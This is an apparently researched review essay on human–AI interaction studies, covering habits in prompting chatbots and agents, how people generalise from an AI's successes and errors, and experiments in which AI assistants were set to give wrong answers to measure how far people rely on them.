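| Seconds spent writing a prompt | 12.0 / 7.2 / 9.6 | 6.9 / 6.8 / 13.8* | 13.8 / 7.7 / 10.3* |
| Similarity between prompts | 0.155 / 0.114 / 0.106* | 0.145 / 0.113 / 0.126 | 0.140 / 0.115 / 0.116 |
| Seconds spent reading a reply | 57 / 41 / 51* | 36 / 42 / 62* | 51 / 46 / 53 |

The clearest pattern is that daily searchers wrote longer prompts and took longer over them. They more likely reused the wording of the task than carried over a habit of typing keywords, since keyword queries are short. Liu and colleagues measured how similar prompts were to the task description by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists, with a score of 1 meaning a near-perfect match. Daily searchers' second prompts had a median score of 0.50, compared with 0.16 for people who rarely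 searched.

The equivalent figures for first prompts are unusable. The paper gives the same medians and spreads for weekly and daily ChatGPT users as for weekly and daily search engine users, which is probably a copying error.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that frequent searchers revise their prompts in small steps, as they would revise a search query. The overall similarity scores don't support this. The scores are 0.145, 0.113 and 0.126 as search-engine use rises, so the people who searched least had the most similar prompts, and the differences aren't significant. A second analysis, which compares each prompt with the one before it, gives the claim some support. Similarity between the third and fourth prompts rises with search-engine use, from 0.15 to 0.20 to 0.30, but the groups didn't differ significantly on the two earlier pairs.

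The evidence about ChatGPT users is more consistent. People with little experience of it repeated themselves more at every step, with a median similarity between first and second prompts of 0.38, compared with 0.25 for daily users. Repetition is not necessarily a fault, though. Someone comparing insulation might sensibly ask the same question about fibreglass, then cellulose, then foam, and would get a high similarity score. Someone who wanders off the subject would get a low score, which could be mistaken for flexibility.

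Differences in wording are even harder to interpret. Daily ChatGPT users used more polite phrases and fewer words such as "this" and "that", which often refer back to something earlier. Frequent searchers used more of these words and fewer hedges such as "maybe". Frequent users of virtual assistants used the fewest hedges and conversational fillers, so their prompts read more like commands. Liu and colleagues describe frequent searchers as treating each prompt as an independent query, but independent queries shouldn't need so many words that refer back. The counts also come from fixed word lists, so "like" always counts as a filler and "that" as a reference back, whatever their role in the sentence.

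Frequent search-engine users wrote longer prompts and took more time in tasks that required a verdict, but not in tasks that required a ranking. A general habit would presumably have affected both.

The larger problem is that past experience was not randomly assigned. People who search every day may also differ from others in education, occupation or patience. Daily searchers in this sample spent 62 seconds reading each reply, compared with 36 seconds for people who rarely searched. The daily searchers may have been more careful workers who would have written longer prompts whatever tools they had used before.

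Requiring at least four prompts also makes the results harder to interpret. The median among weekly and daily ChatGPT users was four, so at least half of them stopped at the minimum. Some would probably have stopped earlier, so their third and fourth prompts may show how people fill a quota rather than how they adapt to a chatbot.

### After a disappointing reply

The later part of the experiment concerns strategy shifts, which are changes in how a user asks, reads or checks. When a reply fell short of people's expectations, their next prompt was longer and used more distinct words than when a reply met or exceeded them. Both differences were significant at the 1% level. The time they took to write the prompt or read a reply did not differ significantly.

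Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that disappointment can loosen fixed habits, but they say people may just be elaborating without changing their approach. The effect also seems small. The paper reports test statistics (10.15 for length and 13.25 for different words) but not how many words people added. If the test pooled every prompt after each person's first, it covered at least 1,350 prompts, and the larger statistic would correspond to at most about 1% of the variation.

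The longer prompts after disappointing replies may not be caused by disappointment. Inexperienced ChatGPT users wrote longer prompts in general and were also more likely to say that a reply had missed their expectation. A comparison that pools all users could therefore show longer prompts after disappointing replies even if no individual changed their behaviour. Comparing each person's prompts after good replies with the same person's prompts after bad ones would avoid this problem, but the paper reports no such comparison.

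Whether replies met expectations was modestly related to how satisfied people felt afterwards. Satisfaction correlated positively with the share of replies that exceeded expectations (0.169) and negatively with the share that fell short (−0.143). The share that fell short had almost no correlation with how successful people thought they had been (−0.045). Time spent writing prompts correlated more strongly with satisfaction (0.192) than any of the expectation measures did.

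Outside an experiment, a disappointed user can also leave. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a project that collected people's conversations and their accounts of how those went. About 62% of the conversations included a follow-up prompt. Participants reported failure in 30% of those, compared with 12% of single-exchange conversations, presumably partly because people follow up when something has gone wrong. One participant stopped because troubleshooting had become too much work. Another got frustrated and "just resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well."

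That second participant illustrates functional fixedness better than most of what Liu and colleagues measured. After trying something harder and failing, the person used the chatbot only in ways they already knew. Their habit came from using the chatbot, not a search engine. Whether it was a mistake depends on whether the chatbot could have done the harder task with a different prompt, or can do it now that models have improved.

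Persisting isn't always the better response, either. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found in experiments that continuing a conversation that had gone wrong was ineffective with the models of the time, and recommended starting a new chat and repeating the same information there. So a participant who answered a bad reply with a longer prompt in the same chat may have shifted to a poor strategy.

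### Fixed habits or efficient ones

A short or repetitive prompt is evidence of fixedness only if a different prompt would have served the user better. For example, one of the prompts that Liu and colleagues collected is "What about foam?" ChatGPT can interpret it from the earlier messages about insulation, so a longer version would have wasted the user's time.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how such habits form, using about 140,000 chats by 7,955 people between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated each request from the phrases around it, such as "please" or "can you". The more active users kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate, but nearly stopped using new kinds of phrasing after about five chats. The fitted curves imply that after 20 chats, an average user had made about 14 kinds of request using only three or four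 kinds of phrasing.

People also tended to keep using phrases from their early chats. Those who wrote "please" in their first five chats used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of early habits from general politeness by allowing each user a different underlying tendency to use each word. This adjustment probably can't separate the two, because saying "please" early on is also a sign of politeness. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish causes.

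Users didn't converge on a shared style as they gained experience. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), 20 users of Microsoft's Copilot likewise described conflicting rules for writing prompts, such as giving as much detail as possible or keeping them short. Perhaps people keep using whatever style they tried first, or chatbots may respond so well to different phrasings that no one style works best.

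Habits loosened when the tool changed. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when it became available on the same site. Their first GPT-4 prompts differed from their last GPT-3.5 prompts about as much as a newcomer's early prompts differ from one another, whereas strict fixedness would predict that people carry on as before. However, these people chose to switch, perhaps because they felt like experimenting. The data also exclude chats that open with a direct factual question, so the findings apply better to drafting or coding requests than to looking things up.

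Researchers disagree about whether prompts get shorter with experience. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. They suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer, which would make short prompts efficient. But *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format, and that heavy users reused templates. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), people with more experience of language models wrote longer queries in an open-ended task, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found.

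These results may be compatible. An experienced user could leave out what the model can guess and add what it can't, so the total length might increase or decrease. Length alone is therefore a poor sign of fixedness.

Typing keywords is a more recognisable habit from search engines. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that keyword queries were still the most common kind in logs from Asta, a set of AI tools for researchers. But queries to Semantic Scholar, an older search engine for scientific papers, have grown more complex over the years, possibly because AI tools have raised people's expectations of search.

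The habit of writing terse prompts can be sensible. Suppose a short prompt takes 10 seconds to write and fails one time in five, while a detailed prompt takes 60 seconds and fails one time in twenty. If each failure takes 30 seconds to fix with a follow-up, the short prompt takes 16 seconds on average (10 + 0.20 × 30) and the detailed one takes 61.5 (60 + 0.05 × 30). The short prompt is then the better choice, provided the person notices the failures and fixes them.

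### What a randomised test would need

To show that old habits cause the behaviour, researchers would have to assign the habits at random. They could build an unfamiliar search tool and have each person use it for a week, through either a keyword box or open conversation. Everyone would then move to the same new AI agent. Some tasks should suit keywords and others conversation, so that the researchers know which approach is better for each task. People with a fixed habit would do well on one set of tasks and badly on the other, while people who were choosing sensibly would switch approaches. Participants should be free to stop when they like, and the researchers should score both their answers and the time they took.

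No study has done exactly this, but two randomised experiments come close to testing parts of it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,893 people had ten attempts to recreate a target image. Each person used one of three randomly assigned image generators: DALL-E 2, the stronger DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote their prompts. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2, and 49% of the improvement came from how they adapted their prompts to the better model. Habit did not stop them from adapting, but they had a target image to compare with their own. Someone asking whether cinnamon helps with diabetes has no such target, and may never find out that a different prompt would have produced a better answer.

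In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to be told that they were using a stronger model than they really were, a weaker one, or the actual one. The participants then recreated an image, wrote a message to an employer and made up funny acronyms. In the acronym task, people who thought they had a stronger model sent more and shorter messages, with less time between them. People who thought they had a weaker model sent fewer, longer and more collaborative messages.

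So a belief about the system can change how people write prompts, whatever tools they used before. The quality of the results depended on which model people actually used, and their beliefs about it had no significant effect. This counts against treating short prompts as a sign of poor use. The evidence is limited, though, because the effect on prompting was weak or inconsistent in the other two tasks, and none of the three involved searching for information. Morabito and colleagues also used GPT-5 to score the results, and its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, so the study could have missed a small loss of quality.

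Liu and colleagues propose hints that show users what a chatbot can do, but they didn't test any. If short prompts are mostly efficient, such hints could slow people down without improving the answers they get.

### From chatbots to agents

The habit of writing short prompts, which saves time in a chat, can waste time with a multi-step agent. If the same two prompts go to a research agent, and a failure wastes a 20-minute run instead of requiring a 30-second follow-up, writing the prompt and recovering from failures takes an average of 250 seconds for the short prompt (10 + 0.20 × 1,200) and 120 seconds for the detailed one (60 + 0.05 × 1,200).

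Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed 31 people thinking aloud as they used Operator or Manus, two commercial agents, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most used chatbots and similar tools frequently, but none had used an agent before. Some gave the agent only the first step of the task, expecting to supply the rest later, as one might with a chatbot. The agents treated that step as the whole task, and the users felt trapped.

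Others instead tried to write a perfect first prompt because they were uneasy about setting off a lot of unnecessary work. Shome and colleagues call this unease "prompt gambling". Some participants had expected too little of the agent. One had planned to find their own source material for some slides and was pleased that the agent did the research itself.

Giving an agent a task one step at a time looks like a habit from chatbots, but the study can't confirm this because it had no comparison group of people who had never used a chatbot. Such people might also have started with just the first step. When an agent produced something poor, several participants preferred to start over because they doubted that it could make fine edits. Starting over was sensible, at least with the chatbots of the time.

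Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied the effects of incomplete requests. They first collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and selected the cases where a researcher rewrote a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information missing from the original. Of those 176 originals, 45% lacked limits such as a time or place, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer. These were useful strategy shifts, since the researchers added information the agent had needed. The figures don't show how often people leave out information in general, because the sample includes only questions that the researchers rewrote.

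The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three standard tests and gave both versions to three agents. Leaving out even one kind of detail, such as the scope or a technical term, could significantly reduce how well the answers met the original need. Some loss was inevitable, because Wen and colleagues graded the answers against a full question that the agents hadn't seen. But the agents also often didn't notice that something was missing, and when they did, they often carried on without asking the user.

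This drift was not visible in the citations. For the two agents whose citations the team could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims citing them did not fall significantly, even when the question lacked every kind of detail. A user could therefore check the sources, find that they all supported the claims, and still have a report on a somewhat different question from the one they had in mind.

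## Experiments on what people expect an AI to get right

People's expectations about what an AI will get right partly determine what they ask it, how they word the question and whether they check the answer. Nobody can test a chatbot on every kind of question, so people try a few and generalise from the results. This works well with other people, since someone who can pass an MBA course can also spell. It is less reliable with AI. ChatGPT passed an operations management course at Wharton but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry".

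### Why people judge an AI as they would a person

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, use that contrast to introduce a theory of how people form these expectations. Its first part, the ability model, describes how people judge each other. In this model, more able people do at least as well as less able people on every task, everyone does worse on harder tasks, and the relative gap between the two groups widens as tasks get harder.

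Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at a subject. Strong students get 99% of easy questions right and 80% of hard ones, while weak students get 80% and 20%. Before seeing any answers, an observer should expect the student to get a hard question right half the time. A single answer changes that expectation:

| Observed answer | Chance that the student is strong | Expected success on another hard question |
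|---|---|---|
| Hard question right | 80% | 68% |
| Easy question right | 55% | 53% |
| Hard question wrong | 20% | 32% |
| Easy question wrong | 5% | 23% |

Success on a hard question and failure on an easy one are the most informative results. It is sound to infer students' ability this way, and the statistical models behind most standardised tests work the same way.

The second part of the theory is projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for the AI:

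Perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

λ ranges from 0, for someone who doesn't project at all, to 1, for someone who projects completely. Projection does no harm if the two kinds of difficulty match. If they don't, a user who projects will come to the wrong conclusion even when reasoning perfectly from the AI's answers.

People may project because a chatbot talks like a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that until recently no machine could keep up a varied conversation, so fluent and relevant language was decent evidence of understanding. It coins the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind humanlike text, much as people see faces in clouds. Users did this even with ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, and knowing that the text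 comes from a computer may not prevent it. The article is a review and doesn't measure how often this impression leads to wrong expectations.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to school maths

Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of August 2023) 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test, and measured how hard each one was for adults. ChatGPT got 82% right, and its success on a problem did not correlate with how hard adults found it.

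They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on ten of the problems, and 222 others to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. People expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, which overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their average prediction of 80% was almost exactly right, so they would have seemed well calibrated from the average alone.

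For each extra percentage point of difficulty for humans, participants' predictions of success fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.65 for a person. Among the most optimistic tenth of those predicting a person's success, the fall was 0.35 points, close to the figure for ChatGPT. Participants therefore seem to have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is good at maths, rather than only partly applying their ideas of human difficulty to it.

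These predictions were inaccurate but not necessarily unreasonable. The participants knew nothing about ChatGPT's record on these problems, and harder problems often involve more steps at which an error can occur. Participants also had to solve each problem themselves before making a prediction, which probably drew their attention to its difficulty.

Dreyfuss and Raux next showed 809 people one of ChatGPT's answers and asked them to re-estimate its chances of solving a different, hard problem. As the theory predicts, success on a hard problem raised expectations more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one. The regression estimates imply that expectations differed by about 13 percentage points between the hard and easy successes, but by only about five between the failures.

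### Generalising from one subject to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the same process across 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 such judgments.

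For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. Seeing an AI correctly answer a question about a sitcom, for example, didn't change how well they expected it to do arithmetic. This seems to conflict with *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), which found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Perhaps people expect strengths to go together within related subjects, such as maths and physics, but not across all subjects.

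Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can serve its users worse if its strengths are hard to predict. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user knows this. A second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus, and its user assumes it can do all three. If each user asks 100 questions of every kind they think their model can handle, the first user gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

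To test this on real models, the team trained a small language model to predict people's expectations, then compared its predictions with how eight models performed. The predicted expectations matched GPT-4's performance best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, with a score of 0.569, but GPT-4 came last for a user who needs to be 99% sure before relying on an answer.

That second result is weaker than it sounds. The scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model, and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At such high stakes, the score also depends almost entirely on how much people doubt, on average, the answers that turn out to be wrong. It doesn't count how many answers are wrong, so making far fewer mistakes does not improve a model's score.

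### How errors change expectations

Errors seem to change people's minds more often than successes do. Vafa and colleagues trained a model that predicted a 46% chance of people revising their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for everyday use, because the team favoured pairs of questions likely to change people's minds. The difference isn't necessarily a bias. If people already expect success, they learn more from a failure, as with the student who got an easy question wrong.

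The kind of error also affects how people rate an AI. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. They rated it about 30 points lower when it missed someone who was barely visible, and about 12 points lower still when it missed someone a human would easily have seen, so most of the penalty was for missing a person at all.

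Dreyfuss and Raux tested the effect of strange errors on 905 current or expecting parents, using real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Every answer the parents saw was useless, but some misunderstood the question in a more humanlike way than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more humanlike error than a discussion of baby food brands. Other parents had rated the paired answers as equally useless.

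Parents' expectations of the chatbot fell 80% more after they saw the less reasonable errors than after they saw the more reasonable ones. Of those who saw the less reasonable errors, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable errors. Only 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use the chatbot.

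Parents rate a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those put off by a strange error may have missed good advice. An advantage of strange errors is that people notice them. A parent who gets an irrelevant answer about baby food will ask again, but a plausible answer to a slightly different question could mislead them.

Learning from errors is even harder when the results come late. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players made up to seven decisions per game, and each affected what happened later. They changed their strategy more after bad games than good ones, but often blamed the wrong adviser or revised decisions that had little to do with the loss. The sample was small. The advisers were also poorly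 trained only in the easiest games, so it is hard to separate reactions to bad advice from reactions to the game's difficulty. Users of a research agent may face a similar problem if a report leads to a bad decision months later and they can't tell which step went wrong.

### Choosing an AI of unknown quality

A user who gets quick feedback can correct a mistaken expectation. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a maths problem to an AI or a human, and learned after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones.

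Half the participants saw an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers. The rest saw a "black box" with no human features. At the end, 34% of the first group chose the AI for everything and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% of the second group. This is some evidence that humanlike presentation encourages projection, but most people in both groups still found the best policy. Using the AI for everything was also only slightly worse than the best policy. Over ten problems of each kind, it would give 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for using humans for everything.

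People often can't see how good an AI system is before they choose it. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let participants either do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. When participants had no information about individual systems, they used AI too little if poor systems were rare and too much if they were common. Both errors could have arisen because people adjusted too little to the number of poor systems. They learned only slightly over ten rounds.

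In one condition, participants underused good systems even though they could see everything relevant about each system's quality. They avoided the poor systems, but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one possible reason.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

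Even someone with a good idea of a model's overall accuracy has to judge whether each answer is right. The probabilities the model assigns to possible answers provide some useful information about this, but users rarely see them and have to rely on the wording.

In the main experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table shows how often confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

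| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 78% | 59% |

Readers were also too confident overall, at least on the multiple-choice questions. As with Schemmer and colleagues' hotel reviews, this is partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. That choice is a less convincing explanation for readers' trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

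Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest were about nine words and gave no reasons. Readers ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with the long versions and 57% with the shortest, which is no real difference. Trusting a fuller explanation can make sense with people, since someone who knows a subject usually has more to say about it, but in this experiment the length depended on the researchers' instructions to the model.

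Readers did respond sensibly to wording such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why models don't express uncertainty this way by default. Training on human preferences may reward detailed, convincing explanations, or a model that has selected an answer may then produce text that supports it.

Participants trusted the models too much, but they would still have done slightly better by always following them. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own final answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

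### Judging one's own work

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge their own performance when they use an AI. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once per problem. Participants averaged 12.98 right answers but thought they had got 16.50. An earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI had averaged 9.45 on the same problems, and ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65.

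This overconfidence may be mostly in ChatGPT rather than in oneself. Participants thought ChatGPT alone would have got about 17.7 questions right, which is four too many, though a few impossible answers may have inflated this average slightly. Someone who believed this and copied its answers would have overestimated their own score by reasoning sensibly from a false premise. Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that, in the chat logs, most people did paste in the questions and accept the output without much challenge.

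A second experiment with 452 people included a group without AI and paid a bonus for accurate self-estimates. Dolan reports that people with AI again scored higher and again overestimated their scores, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the overestimates.

Press coverage has emphasized the finding that people who know more about AI judge themselves less accurately. The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The team also reports that AI removed the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves most. In the raw scores, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7. Using a statistical model, the team attributes this difference to a bias that everyone shared, rather than to poorer self-knowledge among low scorers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve*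 (2026) argues that the Dunning-Kruger comparison is of limited use because AI help separates the quality of people's work from their own competence.

People can also underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores out of six on a final test. On average, they scored higher than they had predicted in all five conditions, by 0.93 points in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with ordinary AI help. The differences between conditions weren't significant, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that AI made self-assessment better or worse. The results may differ from those for the law-school problems because people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones.

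### Whether expectations can keep up

Most of these experiments used models that are now far out of date. Current models would probably get nearly all of Dreyfuss and Raux's school problems right, so anyone who still expected them to get 65% of the hardest ones right would be underestimating them. The overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues found should also shrink as answers improve, even if readers don't change.

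How people generalise will probably outlast any particular model's pattern of errors, and newer models may not help much to correct it. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* describes research in which models rated the difficulty of test questions differently from people, and even GPT-5 could barely predict which questions it would get wrong. Asking a chatbot whether it can handle a question is therefore a poor substitute for a record of its past performance.

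Building such a record takes longer as models improve. If an AI is wrong on one question in 20, a user has to check 59 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If it is wrong on one in 100, the user has to check 299. A user who wants separate records for tax, medicine and history needs that many checks for each, and may have to start again when the provider changes the model, so published tests are more realistic for most people.

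High expectations of an AI are also easier to correct than low ones, because someone who expects too much keeps using it and has a chance to notice its mistakes. Someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 doesn't see its later answers, so they may keep underestimating it however much it improves.

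## Experiments that plant wrong answers

Researchers can't easily study how people respond to an AI's mistakes by waiting for them to happen. Mistakes are rare on easy questions, and people would often have got the hard ones wrong anyway, so it's unclear how much the AI contributed. In 2026, two teams therefore arranged the errors themselves. One decided at random whether an assistant would give the right answer to a puzzle, and the other picked questions that its AI nearly always got wrong.

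### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20.

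For each puzzle, participants could choose whether to consult an assistant running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. In the first study, 238 people had access to the assistant and 121 did not.

People who had the assistant opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Both of these figures include puzzles on which they never opened it.

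The planted errors did less damage than the figure of 79.8% suggests. Out of every 100 puzzles with a planted error, people opened the chat on about 53 and followed the wrong answer on about 42, but they got only about 14 fewer right than people without the assistant. So in roughly two-thirds of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong without it, since the planted error was the one people tend to make unaided.

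The same figures show how accurate the AI would have to be before access to it helped. If p is the share of its answers that are right, access stops helping when

0.710p + 0.315(1 − p) = 0.458, so p = 0.143/0.395, or about 0.36.

So access helps on average if the AI is right more than about 36% of the time, assuming people behave the same way however accurate it is. They might rely more on a better AI, but this would not change the conclusion much. Someone who followed the AI on every puzzle would be right exactly as often as the AI, and so would break even at 45.8%, the accuracy of people without access. In the experiment, the AI was right about half the time, and people with access got about 51% of the puzzles right, five points more than people without it.

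People with the assistant were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Better accuracy justified about half of that 11.7-point difference. People who happened to get more planted errors were not significantly less confident, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

Shaw and Nave expected people in a hurry to rely on the AI more. In their second study, 485 people had the assistant for every puzzle but one, and 228 of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The hurried group opened the chat slightly less often than people with no time limit (on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% and 74.6%). They followed 67.4% of its right answers, compared with 80.3% for the others. Some may have run out of time before they could type the answer.

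Time pressure made people less accurate. On the puzzle without the assistant, 32.6% of the hurried group were right, compared with 46.9% of the others. Hurried people who used the chat at least twice were right 71.3% of the time when its answer was right and 12.1% of the time when its answer was wrong. These people chose to use the chat, so they may differ from the rest in other ways. But the hurried group as a whole got 38.9% right with access to the AI, about six points more than without it, so asking even this AI was reasonable for people with half a minute to solve a puzzle.

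The third study tested whether payment for right answers and immediate feedback would help people catch more of the AI's errors. Of 450 people, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. This group overrode 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

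The table gives the share of puzzles that people got right, with the break-even point worked out as before.

| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Both combined | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 51% | 36% |
| Third study, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 50% | 31% |
| Third study, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63% | 53% |

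People who had money at stake and got feedback did so much better on their own that an AI that was wrong half the time no longer helped them. Exactly how accurate an AI must be to help is uncertain, because each person in the third study did only one puzzle without the AI. But the better people do alone, the more accurate an AI has to be to help them.

Money and feedback together raised accuracy by about 22 points on puzzles people did without the AI, and by about 15 points on puzzles where the AI was wrong. So people in the control group weren't trying especially hard even when they had no AI. Since Shaw and Nave introduced money and feedback together, their experiment can't show which had the larger effect.

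### Film questions and "I don't know"

Everyone in those experiments had to give an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people suspend judgment instead. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

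In Study 1a, people could put each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so in the later experiments the team showed people one of three recorded answers to each question. Half of the participants in Study 2 gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment. In Study 3, the team reminded people of these stakes at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as an AI summary does above search results.

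| | Suspended judgment, without AI | Suspended judgment, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
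| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the other experiments people chose whether to ask the AI, though most of them asked on nearly every question. In Study 4 participants received its advice without asking and suspended judgment just as rarely, so the effect doesn't depend on choosing to consult the AI.

Without stakes, people seem to have copied almost all of the AI's answers. Of the 18 recorded answers, one (that the turtle in *Momo* is green) was acceptable, and another (that the football team wore white with dark blue trim) contained an acceptable answer. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have got between 6% and 11% right, and people with the AI got between 7% and 11% right.

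People were more confident with the AI, even though they got fewer questions right. In Study 2, people with neither the AI nor money at risk had an average confidence of 29.6 on a 100-point scale and got 28% of the questions right, so their average confidence closely matched their accuracy. With the AI and no money at risk, average confidence was 75.9 and people got 10% right. Putting money at risk hardly changed the confidence of people with the AI, which averaged 73.5.

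Stakes made people rely on the AI less. They asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would also make people suspend judgment more often, but that the AI would weaken this effect. Where stakes had this effect, it was similar with and without the AI, and much too small to bring suspended judgment back to its usual level.

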